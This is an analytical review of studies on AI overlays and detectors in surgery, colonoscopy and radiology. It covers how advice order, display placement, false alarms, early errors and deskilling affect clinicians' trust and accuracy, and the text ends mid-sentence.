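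Seeing the AI from the start raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. If those differences are real, showing the AI from the start is the better order on average whenever the AI is right in more than two-thirds of cases, and this AI was right for 94% of all findings. But the differences could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 91% and 90%.

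The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's. Yet the AI was usually right when they disagreed. The radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's in 11% of cases, and the AI was correct more often overall (94% against 90%). Every answer was yes or no, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The four-point gap therefore means that the AI was right in about 7.5 of every 11 disagreements and the radiologists in 3.5. Judging first seems to have reduced the influence of wrong advice largely because the radiologists took little notice of any advice.

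Judging first didn't slow them down, though. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, although those who judged first were less inclined to agree that the AI had made them faster (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with non-experts, one in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice and another in which the order had no detectable effect. Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* reports a comparison of the same two orders for an AI that helps radiologists read ultrasound images, in which the AI's effectiveness depended on the order.

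Surgery makes it harder to keep the two judgements separate. The veterinary radiologists had to enter their answers before they could see the AI's, but a surgeon who glances at the bone and presses the pedal may not have decided anything yet. Pointing to the edge of the sella, or describing it to the assistant, would force a decision and probably take only a few seconds. This works only once for each structure, because switching the overlay off doesn't make the surgeon forget where the AI put the edge. The first outline may still influence where the surgeon extends the opening ten minutes later.

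Making a judgement before seeing the overlay is most practical when the surgeon can pause before a single important step, such as opening bone or cutting a duct. It is much less practical during a nerve block, because the anaesthetist adjusts the probe and needle continuously. In colonoscopy, a polyp can leave the view before the endoscopist has finished judging it. The endoscopist could inspect each stretch of bowel without the AI and then again with it, but that would mean examining the patient twice.

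### On the working image or beside it

The position of the overlay can also influence whether people make their own judgment first. In Liu and colleagues' coffee-machine experiment, people were more likely to choose for themselves first when the advice was on a separate map. Showing the overlay on a second monitor may likewise encourage surgeons to judge first, because the picture in front of them has no outline on it.

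The drawback of showing the overlay on a second monitor is that the surgeon has to match two pictures. On smooth bone with few landmarks, a surgeon could see a correct outline on the second monitor and still misjudge where its edge falls on the main one.

*Evaluating the Effects of Situated and Embedded Visualisation in Augmented Reality Guidance* (Vickery, Brand and colleagues, 2024) compared similar arrangements for people who have to give medical help far from a doctor, such as astronauts and sailors. The analysis covered 23 people with first-aid certificates, who wore a headset and followed a 23-step procedure on a manikin with a simulated abdominal injury. Medical experts wrote the instructions, so no AI was involved. For 11 people, the headset drew marks on the manikin itself. The other 12 saw the marks on a virtual copy above the manikin and had to find the same places on the real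 one, much as a surgeon does with a second monitor.

| Measure | Marks on the manikin | Marks on a copy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest and slowest total times | 273 and 406 seconds | 277 and 560 seconds | .926 (overall times) |
| Errors | No significant difference | No significant difference | .368 |
| Workload (questionnaire score) | 25.6 | 37.7 | .034 |
| Placing electrodes | More accurate | Less accurate | .007 |
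| Pressing the right part of the abdomen | Less accurate | More accurate | .013 |

People with marks on the manikin found the work easier and spent longer looking at the manikin during the precision tasks, 81 seconds compared with 60. They did worse at pressing the abdomen, and Vickery and colleagues suggest this was because tracking faults sometimes moved the marks out of place, which mattered more for small targets. The marks on the copy stayed in place, and the researchers recommend the copy for precise work when marks might be misaligned.

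The accuracy results need some caution. The researchers scored the two groups somewhat differently, because they had to judge placements in the group with the copy afterwards by comparing recordings and photographs. They also allowed a 1 cm margin for the electrodes, which is nearly the width of the sella in the earlier examples. Still, their explanation is plausible for surgery too. A mark on the working image saves effort when it is in the right place, but it can lead the surgeon to the wrong place when it isn't. Developers could put a dependable sella outline on the main monitor and keep a doubtful carotid outline on the second.

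Some guidance doesn't need to line up with the patient at all. Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues, in *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* (2025), tested checklists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest and an air bubble in the bloodstream. In a simulated operating theatre, 24 teams managed crises with a checklist in a HoloLens 2 headset, with a paper booklet, and with no checklist. They missed 15.1% of critical steps with the headset, 18.3% with paper and 29.8% without a checklist. (The abstract gives 8.32% for paper, evidently a misprint, since the results section gives 18.32%.)

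Compared with no checklist, a paper checklist produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement that the AR headset did. The headset's further gain was only just statistically significant (p = .048), and Ebnali Harari and colleagues acknowledge that it could be due to chance. They report no completion times, so it's unclear from the study whether the headset made teams faster. Participants rated the headset as slightly less disruptive than paper.

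Workload depended on the person's role. The researchers estimated it from variations in heart rate. For anaesthetists, it was higher with the headset than with paper or no checklist. For nurses, it was highest with no checklist and about the same with the headset and paper. The researchers note that the anaesthetists' result could reflect closer engagement instead of a heavier burden. Vickery found lower workload, but compared two headset displays and used a questionnaire, so the findings don't contradict each other. The instructions were correct in both studies, so neither can show how people would respond to a wrong instruction from an AI.

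### Checking the overlay against other evidence

To check whether an outline is right, a surgeon needs evidence from another source. The London team's usual checks, image guidance and a Doppler probe, needed no extra equipment. Khan and colleagues don't report how long the checks took or how often the results contradicted the overlay.

| Check | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler probe | Place the probe on the suspected artery and listen for blood flow | Silence doesn't prove that there is no artery |
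| Image guidance | Touch the spot with a tracked pointer and find its position on the scan | The alignment may be wrong, or tissue may have moved since the scan |
| Touch | Press gently with an instrument to feel whether tissue is hard or soft | Different structures can feel alike, and pressing may be unsafe |
| Colleague | Ask someone else to identify the structure | The colleague usually sees the same picture |

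A Doppler probe sends out ultrasound and detects the change in its frequency when moving blood reflects it. The change is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the beam and the flow, so it falls to half its maximum at 60 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees. A clear pulse is strong evidence of an artery, but silence may only mean that the surgeon is holding the probe at the wrong angle. The surgeon should tilt the probe and listen again before treating the area as safe.

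Image guidance can show that the overlay has marked the wrong structure, but it is less useful for locating a structure's exact edge. If the guidance has an error of about 2 mm, it can't resolve a 1 mm disagreement. For a nerve block, the anaesthetist can slide the ultrasound probe along the limb to see whether the coloured structure continues as a nerve should. This takes no extra equipment, but the anaesthetist has to leave the view planned for the injection and find it again.

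A colleague's opinion is most useful if the colleague gives it before seeing the overlay, because otherwise the AI may have influenced both people. Seeing the AI's output before judging a case can also affect whether clinicians think they need a second opinion. In Fogliato's study, when radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start said they would consult a colleague in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. The difference is uncertain because nobody actually consulted a colleague in the experiment and some participants never asked for a second opinion. Still, seeing the AI's output early may have an advantage, since a disagreement can prompt a further check.

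Two aids that use the same input can fail together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an overlay and a second aid each identify a structure wrongly in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Now suppose both aids use the endoscope video, and blood on the lens makes both of them wrong in 5% of cases. To keep each aid's total error at 10%, each must be wrong in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. If those other errors are independent:

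0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

When the two aids share the video, they are both wrong in 5.3% of cases, about five times as many as when they are independent, although neither is less accurate on its own. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the structure is an artery, two wrong answers always agree. When the aids agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.2% if they are independent and about 5.8% if they share the video.

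A second neural network that analyses the same endoscope video is a poor check on the first, even if another company made it, because blood in the view can mislead both networks. It can also mislead the surgeon, who relies on the same video. A Doppler probe detects blood flow independently of the camera. Image guidance is not an independent check on an overlay drawn from a registered scan if both use the same alignment, because an alignment error shifts both the overlay and the pointer's position on the scan. It is a much better check on live recognition, which doesn't use that alignment.

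An independent tool is also less useful if the surgeon uses it only on structures the overlay has marked. If the network marks only part of the carotid and the surgeon places the Doppler probe only on that part, the probe will confirm the outline but miss the rest of the artery. Testing the unmarked bone where the surgeon plans to cut is more informative.

Khan and colleagues expect future systems to analyse video together with image guidance and other tools. This could make the overlay more accurate, but image guidance would then be much less useful for checking it. An alignment error could move the outline and the pointer's reading in the same direction, and the surgeon would see them match despite the error. Developers could avoid this by letting the surgeon display an outline based on the video alone and compare it with the pointer before cutting.

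## How trust and skill change with repeated use

Surgeons who find that the pointer agrees with the overlay in operation after operation may eventually stop comparing them. Repeated use shows operators how often an overlay is right, and it may also change how well they work without one. Colonoscopy is the best place to study both effects because AI overlays have been in routine use there longest. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (El-Mosalamy, Balaha and colleagues, 2026) ranks live polyp detection among the most clinically mature uses of AI in its field.

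In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. Software draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining, and the doctor decides whether to look closer or remove it. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

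Endoscopists in trials usually find more adenomas with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the share of adenomas endoscopists missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with AI. The gains are smaller in everyday practice. Across the 17,604 colonoscopies in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, the detection rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, and the extra adenomas were mainly tiny. A randomised trial, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, found almost no difference (38.4% with AI and 37.7% without). Zhou's own hospital tried a system for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

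### Why most marks are false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it draws a box, because most of the bowel has no polyps. Suppose that 1% of video frames show a polyp, and that the detector marks 95% of those frames (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unmarked (its specificity). All three figures are assumptions. Of 10,000 frames, 100 show a polyp and 9,900 don't:

Polyp frames marked: 100 × 0.95 = 95

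Other frames marked: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Share of marked frames that show a polyp: 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

In a patient with no polyps, every box is false.

The assumed specificity is realistic. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* measured how often six versions or settings of commercial systems wrongly marked a frame. The table combines those rates with the assumptions that 1% of frames show a polyp and that sensitivity is 95%.

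| False marks | Share of frames wrongly marked | Share of marked frames that show a polyp |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest measured | 1.2% | 44% |
| Average measured | 3.2% | 23% |
| Assumed in the example | 5.0% | 16% |
| Highest measured | 5.6% | 15% |

These percentages are for individual frames, but an endoscopist sees boxes that appear, stay for a while and vanish. At 25 frames a second, a ten-minute inspection has 15,000 frames, and the detector in the example would wrongly mark about 740 of them. The endoscopist would see fewer than 740 false alarms, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A fold that looks like a polyp usually keeps looking like one for several frames, and the endoscopist sees those errors as a single false alarm.

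The detector's misses also come in runs of consecutive frames. A polyp that is in view for two seconds appears in 50 frames, and a flat, pale one can look like normal lining in all of them and never get a box. If the detector missed 5% of frames at random, it would still mark the polyp in 47 or 48 of the 50, giving the endoscopist plenty of chances to see the box. An endoscopist therefore can't work out from a per-frame sensitivity of 95% how many polyps the system will miss altogether.

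The number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, note that one common definition includes every false box, however brief, while other studies count only boxes that last at least a second or two. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites an analysis of a randomised trial that found 27.3 false alarms per colonoscopy. It also reports that 91% of false alarms last less than half a second, which would leave about 2.5 longer ones per procedure.

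How long a box stays on screen can help endoscopists judge whether it marks a real polyp. If a patient has two polyps, each boxed for at least half a second, and there are also 27.3 false alarms, about 7% of the boxes mark polyps. Ignoring every box shorter than half a second raises that share to about 45%. However, a polyp glimpsed at the edge of a fold may also get only a brief box, so an endoscopist who ignores brief boxes risks missing it.

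False alarms cost little time. In the same analysis, 5.7% of them needed a closer look, which took 4.8 seconds each:

27.3 × 0.057 × 4.8 s ≈ 7.5 s

That was about 1% of the time spent withdrawing the camera. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* gives a similar figure of 1.6 relevant false alarms per colonoscopy, but it appears to describe the same analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

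Reviews disagree about what causes false alarms. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* attributes them mostly to bubbles and stool, while *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* reports a study in which folds caused 58.9% of them. The latter review also gives an average of 27.3 false alarms, but for a study in which endoscopists filled the bowel with water, so one of the reviews may have cited the wrong study for this number. Hasan and colleagues found that instruments can also set off false alarms.

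False alarms may do more harm by leading endoscopists to remove tissue they would otherwise have left alone than by taking up time. In a 2023 survey about one commercial system, more than 80% of gastroenterologists were concerned about excessive false alarms. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* describes an Australian study in which withdrawal was nearly a minute longer with AI, and the share of removed polyps that were harmless rose from 16.6% to 27%. The study compared its patients with earlier ones, so something other than the AI may have changed, and five other studies in the review found no significant difference in withdrawal time. Still, the rise in the share of harmless polyps is what one would expect if endoscopists sometimes removed tissue because the AI had drawn a box around it.

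### What operators learn from false alarms and misses

False alarms and misses should affect operators differently. An endoscopist who has just seen the AI mark twenty normal folds has good reason to finish what they are doing before checking the next box. If that box marks a real polyp, the polyp may be out of view by then. An endoscopist who has found several polyps that the AI missed will be less willing to assume that an unmarked stretch of bowel is clear.

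Endoscopists see nearly all of the AI's false alarms but only some of its misses. They can usually tell at once when it has drawn a box around a bubble, but they learn that it missed a polyp only if they spot the polyp themselves or a later examination finds it. With experience, they can therefore learn how far to trust the boxes while still trusting unmarked views too much.

A mammography experiment suggests that this overconfidence could reinforce itself. Sánchez describes ten breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI. Readers who find fewer of the AI's misses see less evidence of its errors, so the system seems more reliable than it is. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, and readers could study each image for as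 long as they liked. It is unknown whether endoscopists are affected as strongly, but they have less time to search.

Some evidence suggests that people search differently when AI overlays are on. Zhou cites an eye-tracking experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled significantly less far with the AI on. Their eyes may have gone straight to each polyp, which would be efficient, or they may have looked less at the unmarked lining. Total eye movement doesn't show which happened. A better test would include polyps that the AI missed and record whether viewers looked at them.

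Developers can lower the detector's threshold to reduce missed detections, but this produces more false boxes. One product in the benchmark marked 1.2% of frames wrongly on its "balanced" setting and 2.1% on its "high" setting. If the extra false boxes make endoscopists slow to respond, they lose some of the benefit of a lower threshold. To choose a setting sensibly, developers would need to measure both the number of false boxes and how quickly endoscopists respond to real boxes after many false ones.

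### After an early mistake

Counts of false alarms also don't show how trust develops from the first use. For *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) had 18 people complete three tasks on a laboratory model of an industrial juice mixer. They wore a HoloLens 2 headset while connecting vessels, running pumps and mixing coloured water. An assistant based on a language model gave instructions by chat and voice, and the headset also showed a correct manual.

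In the first task, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. All its instructions in the other two tasks were correct. Participants didn't know about the planned errors, and 11 of the 18 followed at least one of the wrong instructions. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

| When they rated trust | Followed a wrong instruction (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
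|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| After the first task, with errors | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| After the second task, no errors | 2.86 | 2.19 |
| After the third task, no errors | 2.86 | 2.17 |

Trust fell after the errors and didn't recover over 34 correct steps. The change over time was statistically significant (p = .003) and accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ratings (generalised eta squared = 0.10). Trust fell more among people who had avoided the errors, presumably because they had noticed them, but this difference could be due to chance. Scores on a second questionnaire, about trust in language models, didn't change significantly, though answers to its questions weren't very consistent with one another.

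Rejc also compared these participants with 18 others who had used an accurate version of the assistant a few months earlier. After the first task, average trust was 2.63 with the faulty assistant and 3.51 with the accurate one. This difference is large, at nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.95), although its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.76. But average trust already differed before the groups started, at 3.08 and 3.48, which is 0.40 of the 0.88-point gap. Trust fell by 0.45 with the faulty assistant and rose by 0.03 with the accurate one.

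The thesis supports the claim that early errors keep trust low. It can't show that early errors reduce trust more than late ones, because no participant first encountered errors in the third task.

The paper also reports that people with more trust followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.59) and interprets this as trust leading to over-reliance. The reverse is at least as likely, because participants rated their trust after the task, when those who had caught the errors had a reason to lower their ratings. Before the task, the two groups had trusted the assistant about equally. People with higher trust also spent more time looking at the chat window and less at the manual, but time spent on the manual in the first task had no clear relation to how many wrong instructions people followed.

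Trust can partly recover in other circumstances, as it did in the pituitary video experiment when the AI improved on the last clip. Those clinicians could check each outline against the sella, whereas the people mixing juice were learning an unfamiliar task and may have struggled to tell correct instructions from wrong ones until they checked the manual.

This matters for overlays that developers keep updating, as the London team did. Surgeons who remember the outline that overlapped a carotid in the first operation could underuse a later, better version. Showing them how the new version performs on recorded operations would let them revise their opinion before using it on a patient.

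### Detection with the AI switched off

Even endoscopists who trust an overlay the right amount may get worse at finding polyps without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this decline at four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the AI on or off by date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the system.

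| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years in practice. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez more cautiously calls it a "signal" from a single study.

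The caution is justified, because this was an observational study and the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the "after" period. The centres filled the free capacity with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped to test whether they hurried.

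The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for sex and age hardly changed the result (the odds ratio went from 0.70 to 0.69). Zhou still suspects that the groups differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture, and points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI. Detection rates were low, so the results may also apply less to American endoscopists, whose target is 35%.

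The fall varied widely between centres and between endoscopists. Detection dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two, calculated from the published counts. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. If all the endoscopists had kept their original rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients, and the five women account for about 26 of those. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because a group that does unusually well in one period, partly through luck, tends to do less well in the next.

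The results on AI days raise another doubt. A trial of the same product had found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised the starting detection rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate on AI days was 25.3%. The endoscopists may have searched less carefully on those days too. But a change in patients or workload could also explain the shortfall, because it would have lowered detection on all days. A 20% gain on the later rate without AI, 22.4%, would give about 27%, close to the actual figure.

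Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because regular use had made endoscopists worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

Even if AI caused the fall, it may reflect a change of habit rather than deskilling. The study includes about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per endoscopist. Excluded procedures and any screening work would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the thousands each had done before. A few months of AI use seem unlikely to erase so much experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly have AI support may become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite a mammography experiment in which readers found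 less when they expected AI help. If habit is the cause, performance could recover once endoscopists know that the AI is permanently gone.

### What happened when the AI was removed

A Norwegian study, which shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish one, tested this more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The main measure was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

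| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced group's detection rate of 36.3% after removal may overstate any lasting gain, because its later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with fewer polyps. In the statistical model, the group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

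For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, which is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size for polyps of at least 5 mm. Both studies could still be right, because the Norwegian measure excludes smaller polyps, where AI seems to make the most difference, and the Polish study found no change in advanced adenomas. Endoscopists might therefore have become slightly worse at finding polyps under 5 mm without missing more of the important ones. The Polish endoscopists were also switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

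The Norwegian study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the result for inexperienced endoscopists is hard to interpret. They gained about 17 months of experience on average between the first and last phases. If they would normally have improved in that time, a flat result could mean that the AI slowed their learning. Time had no significant effect in the statistical model, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest effect would be easy to miss.

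### Learning with the overlay or depending on it

There is a reasonable case for training people with AI, because a box gives a trainee immediate feedback and can draw attention to a kind of polyp they don't yet recognise. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI, which benefited their patients, and novices also gained most from the UCL overlay on still images. But Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after the AI was removed, and it didn't, so the endoscopists don't seem to have learned much from the boxes.

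Speed may be part of the reason. In the benchmark study, the AI's box appeared a median of 0.48 seconds after the polyp did, while endoscopists took 2.20 seconds to press a key. Some of the human delay was the time needed to press the key, but the box would still often appear before a trainee had noticed the polyp. The trainee then practises judging marked polyps but gets little practice finding unmarked ones, which they must do when the AI is off or misses something.

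Trainers could delay the box by two or three seconds so that trainees can try to find the polyp first. The delay would do no harm on recorded videos, but in a patient the polyp might leave the view before the box appeared. With patients, it would be safer for trainees to inspect some stretches of bowel without AI while a supervisor watches the marked video. Neither idea has good evidence yet. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

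A loss of unassisted skill matters more if endoscopists often have to work without AI. If the system is nearly always available, a small loss might be acceptable in exchange for finding more adenomas overall. But endoscopists still need to find the polyps the AI misses. If they lose the habit of searching areas the AI hasn't marked, the loss could affect every examination, even when the AI is working normally.

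Hospitals could look for a decline by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish trial did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and another 820 done without it afterwards. A large centre could manage that, but one endoscopist would not do nearly that many in a few months. A shorter test on recorded videos showing polyps that the AI is known to miss could check individuals much sooner, but it would measure only whether they notice a polyp on the screen, not how well they move the camera to look for one.

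## Live use, reported injuries and the rules that apply

The colonoscopy studies cover thousands of patients, but surgeons have much less evidence about overlays that outline anatomy during an operation. Khan and colleagues count only a handful of early studies in patients, mostly in general surgery. Their own study, published in October 2026, covers eight people.

### Eight operations in London

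The team planned to enrol six patients but enrolled eight, presumably to make up for two operations in which the AI didn't start. Hani Marcus, the attending surgeon, led all eight operations.

The system failed before the second and third patients' operations, which were on the same day. After a restart, the computer kept trying to boot from unavailable network connections and never loaded its operating system. The team removed those boot options, updated the firmware and had no further trouble. The surgeon had no overlay, even though the neural network wasn't at fault. Surgeons who used such a system routinely would still need to be able to operate without it.

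In the other six operations, four people used the pedal-operated overlay on the second monitor: Marcus, a senior fellow, a resident and a scrub nurse. They had tried the system on a simulator beforehand and had a briefing on its limitations. Their questionnaire scores were:

| What the questionnaire measured | Median score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 4.8 | 5 |
| Acceptability | 4.0 | 5 |
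| Usability | 78 | 100 |
| Trust in automation | 4.3 | 7 |

The team found the system practical but didn't trust it very much. The middle half of the trust scores ran from 3.8 to 4.9, close to the midpoint of the scale. That seems sensible, since the overlay's carotid outlines were often wrong. Trust may have risen as the outlines improved, but the paper doesn't give a trust figure for each operation. At least one of the four users was also far from independent, because Marcus is the paper's senior author and had checked a sample of the outlines used to train the network.

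Reviewers watched recordings of the operating theatre and counted no significant distractions of the surgeon and no disruptions to the team's work, though people paid more attention to the device when it was new and when carotid outlines first appeared. Reviewers could see from the recordings whether a surgeon turned away or stopped work, but not whether the surgeon missed something in the endoscope picture, which the hidden-finding experiments tested. The delay that surgeons noticed in one operation was gone at the next session, after a break in the computer's use.

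Surgical skill averaged 27.2 out of 30 in the six operations with AI, compared with 28.6 in the team's earlier operations. Khan and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful decline. Their case-by-case figures give this view some support, because the two operations without AI averaged 27, with scores of 26 and 28. The overlay is therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores, though two operations are a very small comparison group.

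None of the eight patients had an injured blood vessel or nerve. Three needed hormone treatment before going home. Two needed treatment for low sodium, and one of those two had surgery without AI. These results were similar to the hospital's earlier ones.

Six uses without an AI-related complication say little about how often one would occur. If the true rate were 39%, a run of six operations without one would still happen about 5% of the time:

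(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

Nobody expects a rate anywhere near that high, but the series can't rule it out. The team would need about 300 uses without a complication to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Showing a benefit would take far more uses. If serious injuries occur in 1% of operations and an overlay halves that, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers will probably have to measure something more common than injuries, such as how often the planned opening overlaps an artery.

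A small series is much more useful for finding faults. One "go-zone" drawn over a carotid shows that the model can make that error in a real patient, and the two failed starts revealed a fault that the team could then fix.

The series doesn't show whether the overlay changed any decisions. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on the AI's errors and gave less attention to cases where it might have outperformed the surgeons or changed their minds for the better. They had no comparison group, so they can't say what the surgeons would have done without the outline.

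### The patient in the news

The hospital announced the first operation on 27 August 2026, five weeks before the paper came out. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *World-first*, described brain surgery "guided live by artificial intelligence" that saved a man's sight. In an announcement quoted by Human Progress, the university credited the AI more directly, stating that its first use in live surgery "has protected the sight" of the patient.

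The tumour threatened the man's vision, so its removal is enough to explain why he could see better afterwards. The two patients whose operations went ahead without AI also did well. The surgeons removed all of one tumour and cured the hormonal disease caused by the other. The brain tumour charity brainstrust wrote about the August announcement that one case can't show that the AI caused the outcome.

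The paper also casts doubt on the news accounts. Its first patient, who is not named, was a 48-year-old man with a tumour of similar size, so he is very probably the man in the news. The Next Web reported that the system helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels. But the version used in the first operation outlined only the sella, and that version put part of the safe zone over an artery. If this was the operation in the news, its success depended on the surgeons not following that part of the outline.

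"Guided" also overstates how the team used the system. Khan and colleagues describe it as a training and educational tool at this stage, not a primary aid to decisions. Patient.info's *AI in Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Surgery* summarises the registration of what appears to be the same trial, with a target of 30 patients and an expected end in January 2029. According to this summary, separate screens show the AI's output to junior doctors and nurses, not the lead surgeon, but Khan and colleagues list the attending surgeon among the four users. It is therefore unclear how much the operating surgeon looked at the outline, and so whether it could have helped or misled them.

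Danyal Khan, the resident who led the work, has described a future use that would involve more trust. In an earlier interview quoted by The National, he imagined being unsure whether he had done enough of one step and having an assistant in the background reassure him that experts would now move on. Such reassurance is useful when correct, but a surgeon who already wants to move on may not look hard for evidence that the AI is wrong.

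### Eureka in Japan and London

On 4 June 2026, surgeons at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, used a Japanese system called Eureka to remove part of the bowel of a woman in her 60s. The Independent's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026) reported that this was Eureka's first use in surgery outside Japan. The system colours structures on the surgical video, for example turquoise for connective tissue and green for nerves. The surgeon can leave the colours on or have them pulse, so that the tissue beneath is visible at intervals.

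Kapil Sahnan, the surgeon, said he hoped that Eureka would prevent errors, and that work was under way on how to prove its advantages. London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon* states less cautiously that the system reduces the risk of accidental injury, though it adds that St Mark's is one of the sites helping to evaluate it. Sahnan also said that the computer can see things "before the human eye can". The system may well mark a faint nerve before a busy surgeon notices it, but it learned from videos that people had labelled, so somebody had to be able to recognise such nerves.

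Most of the published evidence comes from Japan. Anaut (2024), the company behind Eureka, announced that the health ministry had approved one version, Eureka α, on 12 April 2024. It highlights loose connective tissue, the soft layer between structures that surgeons can cut through with little risk of damaging either side. The London system also coloured nerves, so surgeons can't use results for Eureka α to judge how far to trust the green areas.

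Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence is useful*, compared 54 keyhole hernia repairs using Eureka α with 454 without it. They describe this as the first report on surgical outcomes with such a system. Operations averaged 38.6 minutes with the AI and 48.6 without. When the researchers matched 53 patients from each group by age, health and type of hernia, the difference in time was similar (38.5 and 49.2 minutes), and two patients in each group had complications.

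Saving ten minutes in a 50-minute operation is a large gain, but the AI may not have caused it. One surgeon performed every operation, and all those without AI came first, going back to February 2020. The matching didn't account for the date, so it compared the surgeon's recent work with operations up to five years older. Mita and colleagues acknowledge that experience and better teamwork may explain part of the gain. Operation times also became much more consistent (the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 6.3 minutes), but this could equally be due to the AI or to a practised team. Comparing the AI operations with the last 54 without AI would have been fairer, and a graph of every operation in date order would have shown whether times were already falling.

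The accuracy figures give another reason for caution. Mita and colleagues cite a Dice score of 0.46 and a recall of 0.53 from Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer*, whose team included Anaut staff and Mita himself. If both figures come from the same totals, they also determine the precision, P:
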